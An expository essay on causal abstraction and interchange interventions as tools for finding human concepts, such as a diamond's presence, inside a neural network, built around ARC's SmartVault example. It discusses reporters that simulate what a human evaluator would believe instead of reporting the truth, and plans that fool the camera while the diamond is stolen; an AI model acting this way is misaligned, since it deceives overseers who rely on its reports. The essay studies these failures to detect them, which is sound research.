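# Causal abstraction as a way to match human concepts to variables inside an AI model

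## The diamond in the vault and its counterpart inside a predictor

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed system. The simple model might have five variables that a person can name, while the detailed system might be a neural network with billions of internal values, called activations. Scientists have used the idea to analyse weather patterns and human brains. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, proposed it as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by finding the algorithm its parts carry out. Networks are in one respect easier to study than weather or brains, because a researcher can read and overwrite every activation exactly, and so can test claims about a network's internal computation by direct experiment.

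Researchers could use such experiments to find whatever inside a network corresponds to a familiar human concept. This matters most when people cannot check the network's outputs against the facts, as in the much-discussed example of a diamond in a vault.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robber, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera's observations so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge how good the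 predicted videos look, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video scores highest under that model.

The weakness of these judgments is that they are based on the video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera scores as well as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would make such plans harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A capable enough search might find a way around any given set of sensors, and they see something unstable in having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

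"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The paper argues that the predictor has an answer to give. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a robber is about to tamper with the camera, then the tampering must figure somewhere in the computation behind the forecast. This seems right for the cases the paper describes, though it doesn't formally define what it means for a predictor to "know" something and relies instead on human judgment of clear cases. The paper calls the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

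A reporter is a function that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms. The simplest reporter is a second output attached to the predictor's network. People train the reporter on scenarios easy enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer correctly in scenarios they cannot follow.

### Why two very different reporters look alike

To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark which variables depend on which. Some variables may be familiar (whether the diamond is in the room) and others much more detailed (the voltage on a particular wire). The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, infers probabilities for the rest, and reads off the second part of the video. The human also has a Bayes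 net, but with different variables. They grant that no real network will be this tidy, but they want a training method that works in the worst case, so failing on this predictor is enough to rule a method out.

Ideally, each variable in the human's network is some function of variables in the predictor's. The human might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is what occupies that position. A short program can go through the positions, find the diamond, check which of the human's values covers those coordinates, and set the human's variable accordingly. A reporter that works this way is a direct translator. ARC's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, states the underlying assumption that both networks reflect the same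 reality and that some mapping between them exists, even though nobody knows how to find it.

The unwanted alternative is a human simulator, a reporter that takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from seeing them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two cases with identical videos, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

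Such pairs do not help during training, because the labels come from people. Where people judge correctly, their beliefs match the facts, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. If people sometimes judge wrongly, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that formalizes this worry. In one of their examples, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the data fit two policies equally well, one that says whether the code is correct and one that says what the engineer would say. The policies diverge on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers any training method that is indifferent between systems performing optimally on the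 training distributions. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest system. The theorem does not establish how likely this outcome is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under a range of oversight quality, still starts from the distinction between an honest system and a simulator of the evaluator.

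If behaviour cannot separate the two reporters, telling them apart requires examining the internals of the reporters or the predictor. Christiano and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion, then try several ways of penalising the human simulator for how it computes its answers. The theorem also leaves out a difficulty. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI system share one set of variables, so a question about the diamond automatically refers to something in the system's model. Nobody has justified that assumption for the vault.

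### Ontology identification

In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of how two ontologies can fail to match also concerns diamonds. In *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, the task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks precise because one can define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

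Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. They build a world-model in which every atom is a basic object with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The program can then measure diamond by counting the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. Later, experiments reveal protons and neutrons. A person would say that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and would keep counting. The program has no rule for making that connection. If it can only consider universes of indivisible atoms, the simplest hypothesis that fits the new data is an enormous computer, made of such atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the program's camera. The program would then try to increase the diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. Yudkowsky knew of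 no formula that would yield the commonsense response, which he calls utility rebinding.

The story combines two kinds of ignorance. People may not know what diamonds are fundamentally made of, or they may know and still be unable to find diamonds in the machine's representation. The vault mainly raises the second problem, which can arise without new physics. According to the Arbital article, trouble should start before any new physics is discovered, when a system merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

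Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case of their own problem, in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that has some correspondence to the human's, and the hard part is finding that correspondence. In their textbook example, the predictor models atoms and the human models rigid bodies. They worry more about a messy mismatch, where the predictor's variables are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not be anything a person would recognise as a concept. But they ask only for answers that are unambiguous to someone who understands the situation. They can therefore leave open Yudkowsky's question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for a diamond maximiser, while still needing to know whether a thief has taken the diamond.

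### Defining the diamond by what it does

A definition of the diamond in terms of the format is useless if the format is unknown. One could instead define the diamond by its place among causes and effects, then look for whatever occupies that place in the predictor. Philosophers developed this kind of definition for other purposes. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis recounts the logician Frank Ramsey's proposal to replace a theory's unfamiliar terms with variables introduced by "there exist". Lewis later explained the method through a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

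A detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, so X just means the person who did what the story says X did. Replacing the names with "there are three people such that" gives the story's Ramsey sentence, which explains as much as the original. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all of this and no other trio did, it follows that X is Plum. We deduce this identification rather than assume it for convenience.

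Lewis wanted the same deduction for minds. Pain is by definition whatever occupies a certain causal role, physiology finds that a certain neural state occupies it, and so pain is that neural state. For the vault the argument would run:

1. The variable "diamond present" is whatever occupies causal role R (by definition).
2. Feature F of the predictor occupies role R (by experiment).
3. Therefore F is the predictor's variable for "diamond present".

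This kind of definition is attractive because it doesn't mention carbon, coordinates or the predictor's file format. But it works only under certain conditions, which Lewis states plainly. If two trios fit the detective's story equally well, he is inclined to say that the names refer to nobody. If no trio fits because the detective made one small slip (the bomb went in at 11:37), the names refer to the nearest fit, provided there is only one nearest and it is near enough. Lewis calls the notion of a near fit hard to analyse but easy to understand. A neural network will rarely fit a human story exactly, so applying the definition there requires an analysis of near fit. The conditions are also in tension, because adding detail to the story rules out rival candidates but makes it likelier that nothing fits all of it.

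The researchers who devised the vault example use something close to a role definition when they discuss awkward cases. They imagine people who think miasma causes flu, and an AI system that models viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the people's only explanation for that sort of pattern, the system should answer that miasma was present, because something real is producing the pattern. If someone poisoned the guests one by one, it should not. The answer depends on the causal history behind the observations. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* makes a similar point about training labels. A label sits at the end of a causal chain that runs from an object, through someone's eyes, to that person's verdict, and the aim is for the system to pick out the object.

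In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect this tradition to neural networks. They find it natural to suppose that if a simple causal model correctly describes a network, the part of the network matching one of the model's variables inherits that variable's meaning. They assume that the network's inputs and outputs already mean something, an assumption that also matters for the diamond.

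### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and mechanisms, which are fixed functions that each compute one variable's value from other variables. A variable's causal role is what determines it and what it determines in the model. The following causal model of the vault has five variables that take the values 0 and 1.

- T is 1 if a thief takes the diamond.
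- C is 1 if a screen showing a diamond covers the camera.
- D is 1 if the diamond is present, so D = 1 − T.
- A is 1 if the scene will look as though the diamond is there, so A = max(D, C). A viewer goes by looks, so A is also what the viewer will believe.
- V is the video, 1 if it shows a diamond, and V = A.

T and C are inputs, so their values come from outside the model. Given those values, the equations determine D, then A, then V. There are four possible runs.

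| T | C | D | A | V | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Diamond safe, camera clear |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Theft in plain view |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Diamond safe behind a screen |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Theft behind a screen |

In this toy vault model, a direct translator reports D and a human simulator reports A. The columns for D and A differ only in the last row. If people label only cases they can judge correctly, the training data will omit that row, and more such data won't distinguish the translator from the simulator.

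The equations contain more information than the table because they also determine what would happen under an intervention. An intervention overrides the mechanism of one variable, usually by fixing its value, and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on either, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame.

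In the first row of the table, T = 0 and C = 0. To intervene and make D = 0, we replace the equation D = 1 − T with D = 0. T stays at 0 because the diamond has no effect on the thief in this model. Then A = max(0, 0) = 0, so V = 0, and the video changes from showing a diamond to showing an empty pedestal.

If we make the same intervention starting from the third row, where T = 0 and C = 1, T again stays at 0. But now A = max(0, 1) = 1, so V = 1 and the video still shows a diamond. The mechanisms are the same as before, but the diamond's presence determines the picture only when the screen isn't blocking the camera.

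Both interventions produce a state that no choice of inputs could, in which the diamond is gone but no thief took it. Someone who learns that the diamond is missing should infer a theft, but someone who removes the diamond from the model has learned nothing about thieves. Intervening also distinguishes D from A, which the first two rows cannot do because D and A always have equal values when C = 0. Fixing D at 0 also changes A to 0, while fixing A at 0 leaves D at 1.

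The diamond's role seems easy to write down. D is the variable that theft switches off and that, together with the screen, determines how things look. Written as a Ramsey sentence, this becomes "there are quantities t, c, d and a in the predictor such that d = 1 − t, a = max(d, c) and V = a."

The diamond may not be the only variable that fits the story's description of it. Suppose the predictor also has a variable N, equal to 1 if nobody puts up a screen, so that C = 1 − N. Let N stand in for t, the screen C for d, and the diamond D for c. Every equation still holds, even under interventions, because swapping D and C doesn't change max(D, C). The screen then fits the description of the diamond too, so by Lewis's rule "diamond" would refer to nothing in the predictor. We can avoid this by making theft one of the terms understood in advance, for instance by tying t to inputs in which a thief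 plainly carries off the diamond.

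## When a simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one

The toy vault model's five variables are each 0 or 1, while a predictor's activations are mostly arbitrary real numbers. Checking whether some quantity d in the predictor obeys d = 1 − t requires a rule for reading the five values off the activations, and a rule for which changes to the activations count as intervening on d. Causal abstraction supplies both rules and a condition that connects them. It applies directly to neural networks because a network is already a causal model. Each activation is a variable, and the weights determine how it depends on earlier activations.

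### Two maps and a condition

Let L be the low-level model, meaning the detailed system, and H the high-level model, meaning the simple one. A state map, τ (tau), takes a full set of values for L's variables and gives a full set of values for H's. An intervention map, ω (omega), takes an intervention on L and gives an intervention on H. Write Run for the values that all of a model's variables end up with once we work through its mechanisms. The condition is that, for every low-level intervention i that ω translates,

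τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the detailed system and then translate the result, while on the right we translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the simple model. Both must give the same high-level values. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the condition also covers ordinary runs.

Suppose the vault's pedestal has two trays. A detailed model has the inputs T (theft) and C (camera covered), and a further input U, which is 1 if the owner put the diamond in the left tray and 0 if in the right. P1 is 1 if the left tray holds the diamond, which happens when T = 0 and U = 1. P2 is 1 if the right tray holds it, which happens when T = 0 and U = 0. The scene's appearance is A = max(P1, P2, C), and the video is V = A.

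τ maps this detailed model to the toy vault model by copying T, C, A and V, ignoring U, and setting D to 1 if exactly one tray holds a diamond and to 0 if neither does. There is only one diamond, so τ is undefined for states in which both trays hold one. ω maps the intervention "set P1 and P2 to 0" to "set D to 0".

With T = 0, C = 0 and U = 1, emptying both trays in the detailed model gives A = max(0, 0, 0) = 0 and V = 0. The function τ maps this result to D = 0, A = 0 and V = 0. Setting D to 0 in the toy vault model, with the same T and C, gives the same values.

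Suppose we now empty only the left tray. This removes the diamond if it was there and changes nothing if it was in the right tray. No intervention on D behaves like this, so ω has to leave this one untranslated. An abstraction's guarantees therefore cover only the low-level interventions that ω translates, and a claim of abstraction is stronger when that set is larger.

### How the definition became stricter

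Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the condition in 2017 under the name exact transformation. They worked with probabilistic models, in which outside factors vary at random, so their version compares probability distributions over outcomes. They also required ω to preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must extend the other's.

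*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of an election. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition, and the campaign for it can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual voters with three group totals and the final count with a variable for which side won. It is an exact transformation of the detailed model if the only interventions are on the advertisements. An intervention that makes voter 3 vote yes has no clear translation, because the high-level model has no variable for an individual voter.

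The election is a harmless example, but Beckers and Halpern show that exact transformations can also connect models that differ in important ways. Some of these cases depend on the choice of probabilities. Imagine a faulty camera that half the time, at random, shows a diamond as an empty pedestal and an empty pedestal as a diamond. Whatever we do to the diamond, the video shows one with probability 1/2. A model in which the video is random and the diamond has no effect on it gives the same probabilities under every intervention. The two models are therefore exact transformations of each other, even though removing the diamond would always have changed the faulty camera's picture. Beckers and Halpern's remedy, uniform transformation, applies to the underlying deterministic models, so two models can't match merely because of a convenient choice of probabilities. Geiger and colleagues leave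 probability out of their version because they study networks that compute deterministically.

Choosing ω freely is more dangerous. Suppose that in one model the camera is clear and V = D, with the diamond present unless someone removes it. In a rival model, V = 1 whatever happens to the diamond. Suppose also that removing the diamond is the only intervention we consider, and ω translates it as "remove the diamond and blank the video". The rival then passes even though it has no causal link from D to V, because the translation includes blanking the video. The two models agree when nobody intervenes, and the translated intervention gives D = 0 and V = 0 in both.

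Beckers and Halpern rule this out with τ-abstraction, in which τ determines ω. If the low-level states compatible with an intervention translate into exactly the high-level states where D = 0, the intervention must translate as "set D to 0" and nothing more. The rival model fails because setting D to 0 in it leaves V at 1.

A modeller could still choose which interventions to allow. Suppose we allow interventions only on T and C in the detailed vault model, and our high-level model has A = max(1 − T, C), so that the theft affects the appearance directly and D = 1 − T is a by-product with no effects. This model passes every test because no test intervenes on D. Strong abstraction requires the high-level model to correctly predict the effects of all interventions on its variables, including D. We need this requirement to find the diamond by its causal role, because that role includes the diamond's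 effects.

Constructive abstraction is the strictest notion in the series, and Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most useful in practice. It also restricts the form of τ, which must compute each high-level variable from its own separate group of low-level variables. In the vault example, P1 and P2 form the group for D. Because τ cannot use one low-level variable for two high-level variables, a claim of abstraction is easy to check, but the restriction is too strict for most neural networks.

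### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues use a version of constructive abstraction in which some low-level variables may belong to no high-level variable, and ω translates only interventions that fix whole groups of low-level variables. They prove that every such mapping breaks down into three operations.

1. Dropping variables removes some variables and connects whatever determined them directly to whatever they determined. One of their examples is bubble sort, a method that sorts a list by passing through it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. If we drop the variables for the individual comparisons, we get a model of how the list looks after each pass.
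2. Merging variables turns a group of variables into a single variable whose values are combinations of the old ones. P1 and P2 become one variable with values such as (1, 0).
3. Merging values treats different values of a variable as the same. The values (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become D = 1.

Abstractions most easily go wrong in the third operation. Suppose C had three values, for an uncovered camera, a camera behind a picture of a diamond and a camera behind a black cloth. If we merged the last two into "covered", no fixed function could compute how an empty vault looks, because the picture makes it look full and the cloth doesn't. Beckers and Halpern similarly warn that replacing variables X, Y and Z with their sum fails if two settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes.

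A causal model can also mislead by merging too little. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it would be odd to say that it did so because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. A model that merges the shades into "red" better describes what determines whether the bird pecks.

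### A network that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a small example of all this in a neural network. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects either match within both pairs or differ within both pairs. Psychologists use such tasks to test abstract reasoning, and chimpanzees can pass them, but pigeons so far haven't.

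The high-level model is a circuit with four inputs, X1, X2, X3 and X4, each 0 or 1. Its other three variables use the same mechanism, XNOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. S1 is the XNOR of X1 and X2, S2 is the XNOR of X3 and X4, and the output O is the XNOR of S1 and S2.

The low-level model is a network with the same four inputs, two hidden layers (h1 to h4 and g1 to g4) and one output, Y. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. In the matrices below, each row lists the weights from one unit, and each column lists the weights into one unit.

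```
        W1                    W2               W3

 1  -1   0   0         1  -1   1   0           1
-1   1   0   0         1  -1   1   0           1
 0   0   1  -1        -1   1   0   1         -0.99
 0   0  -1   1        -1   1   0   1         -0.99
```

From W1, h1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and h2 = ReLU(X2 − X1). Let p = h1 + h2, which in an ordinary run is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs. Let q = h3 + h4, which works the same way for the second pair. W2 then makes the second hidden layer ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

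Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

The minus signs in W3 are a correction. The paper prints the last two entries as positive, which would make Y = 1.98 when both pairs differ and give the wrong answer. *Causal Abstraction* includes the minus signs in its formula for a larger version of the network.

To map the network to the circuit, we match the inputs one to one. We assign h1 and h2 to S1, which is 1 if the two are equal and 0 if not, and h3 and h4 to S2 in the same way. O is 1 if Y is 0 or less. The units g1 to g4 correspond to nothing in the circuit, so we drop them.

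In an ordinary run with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the circuit gives S1 = 0, S2 = 1 and O = 0. In the network, the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so p = 1 and q = 0. The second hidden layer is (1, 0, 1, 0), and Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Y is above 0, so it translates to O = 0, which agrees with the circuit, as do the values for S1 and S2.

Next, we keep the inputs and set h3 to 1 and h4 to 0. These values are unequal, so ω translates the intervention as "set S2 to 0". The first hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), so p = 1 and q = 1, the second hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), and Y = ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, which translates as O = 1. In the circuit, S1 is 0 and we have set S2 to 0, so O = 1 as well. The objects in the second pair still match, but h3 and h4 now have the values for a pair that differs, and the output depends on those values. Geiger and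 colleagues treat the possibility of this kind of error as one condition for saying that part of a system represents something.

Four cases cover every combination of S1 and S2, whether it comes from the inputs or from interventions.

| S1 | S2 | p | q | Y | O from network | O from circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
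| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The abstraction holds only if the mapping for S1 is limited to the pairs of values for h1 and h2 that inputs of 0s and 1s can produce, which are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the second pair matches and we set h1 and h2 both to 1. They are equal, so the rule as stated gives S1 = 1, and the circuit's output is 1. But p is now 2, so Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network's output translates as 0. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because they copy values from a run on another such input.

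### Recarving the variables

That network was designed by hand so that each pair had its own neurons. Training rarely separates variables this way. It tends to spread one variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to carry other variables. Constructive abstraction can't describe this arrangement because it assigns each neuron to at most one high-level variable.

Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example. Two inputs, X1 and X2, are each 0 or 1, and the network stores them in two neurons after rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees:

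- Y1 = 0.940 X1 + 0.342 X2
- Y2 = −0.342 X1 + 0.940 X2

The output is 1 if both inputs are 1. Its mechanism undoes the rotation, so the network always gives the correct output, but neither neuron alone holds X1 or X2. If both inputs are 1, the neurons hold 1.282 and 0.598. To change the stored value of X1 to 0 without changing X2, we have to set the neurons to 0.342 and 0.940. Changing only one neuron changes both stored values.

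The solution is to describe the network in different coordinates before grouping anything. A translation is a one-to-one map φ from the states of the old variables to the states of a new set of variables, so it loses no information. To find the new mechanisms, we convert a state back to the old variables, apply the old mechanisms and convert the result to the new ones. In this example, φ rotates the two neurons back by 20 degrees. The first new coordinate then equals X1, the second equals X2, and the output is 1 if they sum to 2.

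Interventions change too, because setting the first new coordinate to 0 gives both neurons new values that depend on what X2 would have been. In the old variables, we therefore replace mechanisms with new functions instead of constants. These replacements still behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. The order doesn't matter when we intervene on two different coordinates, and a second intervention on the same coordinate overrides the first. Geiger and colleagues prove that, with interventions of this sort, a translated model is always an exact transformation of the original.

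H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. We first rewrite the low-level variables using an invertible function, then drop, merge and simplify as before. When the function is applied to a network's activations and some of the new coordinates are assigned to high-level variables, it is called an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained to compare pairs, researchers found no grouping of whole neurons that matched the circuit, but rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal it. They treat abstraction-under-translation as a minimum requirement for saying that a system implements an algorithm.

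### A circuit that matches only after an odd recarving

A translation can't introduce an error of its own, but it can make a system appear to work in a way it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues show this with a second circuit for the same task, with the same four inputs. A variable F is 1 if X1 = X2. Another variable, E, is 1 if the two pairs show the same relation, and a single mechanism computes it from all four inputs. The output O is a copy of E. Nothing depends on F, and no variable records whether the second pair matches.

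We can translate this model by renaming F to S1 and replacing E with a variable S2 that is 1 if F = E and 0 otherwise. The translation is one-to-one because F and S2 together determine E. The translated model is exactly the first circuit. For example, inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give F = 0 and E = 0, which translate to S1 = 0 and S2 = 1, the same values as in the first circuit.

With these inputs, setting F to 1 in the second circuit leaves E and O at 0. In the new variables, this changes S1 from 0 to 1 but also changes S2 from 1 to 0. To set S1 to 1 by itself, we must fix F at 1 and also replace E's mechanism with one that depends only on whether X3 = X4. Then E = 1 and O = 1, as the first circuit requires. (The paper lists these replacements under setting S1 to 0, but that requires F to be 0 and E to be 1 when X3 and X4 differ.) The intervention is strange because it makes the circuit compare the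 second pair separately, which it never did before.

If the definition permits this translation, the second circuit counts as comparing each pair and then comparing the results, though many people would deny that it works this way. Geiger and colleagues accept this result for a minimal notion of implementation, because the redefined variables let someone control the circuit in the way the simple model predicts. They attribute the opposite intuition to ideas about what makes a good explanation, in particular whether it helps predict what a system will do in new cases.

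A rule that allowed only rotations would exclude this recarving, since XNOR is not a weighted sum of its inputs. In a predictor, the choice of which alignment maps to allow also determines which internal quantities could be matched to the diamond. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if every alignment map is allowed, almost any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it.

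## Swapping internal states between inputs to test a hypothesis

Suppose a researcher thinks a group of activations in the predictor may correspond to D, the variable for the diamond in the toy vault model. To test this against the abstraction condition, the researcher sets D in the toy model, makes the matching change in the predictor, and compares the results. Changing the predictor is harder than setting D, because the group may contain thousands of activations and nobody can write down the pattern that stands for "no diamond". An interchange intervention copies the pattern from another run. The researcher runs the predictor on an input in which the diamond is missing, stores those activations, and inserts them into a run on a different input.

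### The procedure

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S1 = x + y, stores the result at some location L1, and then adds z. The test runs the network on a source input, here (4, 5, 6), and copies the state at L1 into a run on a base input, here (1, 2, 3).

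1. Run the network on the source and store the activations at L1.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite L1 with the stored activations and let everything that depends on L1 recompute.
3. Make the same swap in the high-level model. S1 is 4 + 5 = 9 on the source, and with S1 fixed at 9 the base gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the two outputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network also gives 12.

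Without a swap, the network gives 6 on the base and 15 on the source. An output of 6 after the swap would suggest that the network doesn't use L1, and an output of 15 would suggest that L1 already carries the sum of all three numbers. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every base and source, then every setting of S1 has a counterpart at L1. Geiger and colleagues show that if the outputs also match for swaps at the location that holds z, the adding algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

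Another advantage of copying is that a copied state contains only values that some input produces, which rules out settings like h1 = h2 = 1 in the network that compares two pairs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that several research groups prefer swaps to added noise or fixed constants for this reason. The combination of copied and original activations can still be one that no input produces, as when D comes from a run with a theft and everything else from a run without one.

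When a variable is spread over many neurons, the swap takes place in the coordinates of an alignment map. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, write the new activations for a rotated subspace as

h_base + W Wᵀ (h_source − h_base),

where the columns of W are perpendicular directions of length 1. Wᵀ reads off how far the source differs from the base along those directions, W converts the difference back into neuron values, and everything perpendicular to W keeps its base value. In the two-neuron example with the 20-degree rotation, W is the single direction (0.940, −0.342), and the formula replaces the stored X1 without changing the stored X2. Researchers usually have to learn W from data, but the test is the same wherever W comes from.

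### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match a simple model on every swap, so researchers report how often they do. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network's output equals the high-level model's) / (all swaps tried).

If the source and base inputs are always the same, swapping changes nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. IIA is a harder test when the inputs differ. Stanford AI Lab points out in an introduction to the method that a network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have imperfect IIA, because it reaches its answers differently from the high-level model.

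The number of possible swaps grows quickly. If each position in the comparison task's two pairs can hold any of three shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of a base and a source. Giving each of the two intermediate variables its own source raises the number of combinations to 531,441. For larger tasks, researchers have to sample, and the score then depends on the sample. Geiger and colleagues account for this in *Causal Abstraction* by defining IIA as an average over a probability distribution that the researcher chooses.

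The choice of source can determine whether a swap distinguishes between two hypotheses. One example is a multiple-choice task from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which covers language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The base prompt states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with four options lettered A to D. Brown is last, next to the letter D. The hypothesis is that some site in the network (any set of activations or new coordinates that we might swap) carries the position of the right option. For the source, we use a prompt with the letters P, Q, R and S, in which brown comes second. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer B after the swap, because B is the second letter in the base. If it answers Q, the site carries the letter itself. If the source also used the letters A to D, both hypotheses would predict B. Mueller and colleagues fix the source for each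 base because they think this choice largely defines the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition to find such variables, uses the same procedure and calls the score faithfulness.

A high IIA is evidence about the pairs in the sample, and Chang and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish an exact abstraction. Untested pairs could give different results, and the test compares only outputs. The abstraction condition requires every high-level variable to match after an intervention, including variables that don't affect the output on that input.

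### Someone has to know the right answer

Step 3 of the procedure assumes that we can run the high-level model on both inputs. This assumption is easy to overlook for addition, because anyone can work out S1 from the inputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues rely on it to construct the state map, which assigns each pattern of activations at a site the value that the high-level variable takes on the input that produced the pattern. If two inputs produce the same pattern but the variable has different values on them, no such map exists and the claim of abstraction fails.

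This construction requires people to know the variable's true value for each input used, but not to decode the activations. In the benchmark tasks, researchers know the value because they generate the prompts and know where the right option is. In the vault, people have to work out T and C from the predictor's inputs, and for some action sequences they can't.

To predict the video after a swap of D, we need only two of the four facts about a pair. The toy model gives V = max(D, C), with D from the source and everything else from the base, so

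V = max(1 − T_source, C_base).

We only need to know whether a thief took the diamond in the source input and whether a screen covers the camera in the base input.

### Sixteen swaps in the vault

Now suppose that the site actually carries A, how the scene will look. The swap then brings over the source's appearance, including the effect of any screen there, and the predictor gives

V = max(1 − T_source, C_source).

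The toy model has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs of a base and a source. In each cell below, the left number is V if the site carries D, and the right number is V if it carries A. Bold marks the pairs where the two numbers differ.

| Base | Source: safe, camera clear | Source: theft in plain view | Source: safe behind a screen | Source: theft behind a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, camera clear | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | **0, 1** |
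| Theft in plain view | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | **0, 1** |
| Safe behind a screen | 1, 1 | **1, 0** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Theft behind a screen | 1, 1 | **1, 0** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the last column, the source has a theft behind a screen. Copying D into a base with a clear camera removes the diamond but doesn't add the screen, so the video shows an empty pedestal. Copying A instead makes the video show a diamond. The results reverse when the source has a theft in plain view and the base has a screen. Copying D then leaves a diamond in the video because the screen hides the loss, while copying A makes the pedestal look empty despite the screen.

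The numbers agree on 12 of the 16 pairs. If we test the appearance variable as though it were the diamond, it scores 75%.

A site that the predictor never uses also scores 75%, so this score alone isn't evidence of partial success. Swapping such a site leaves the base's video unchanged, and for 12 of the pairs the correct prediction is that the video won't change. A site that holds D and C together also scores 75%, because copying both reproduces the source's whole appearance, as copying A does. An IIA figure therefore means little without a comparison. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which uses the tasks from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, includes a random subspace of the same size at each site as a floor.

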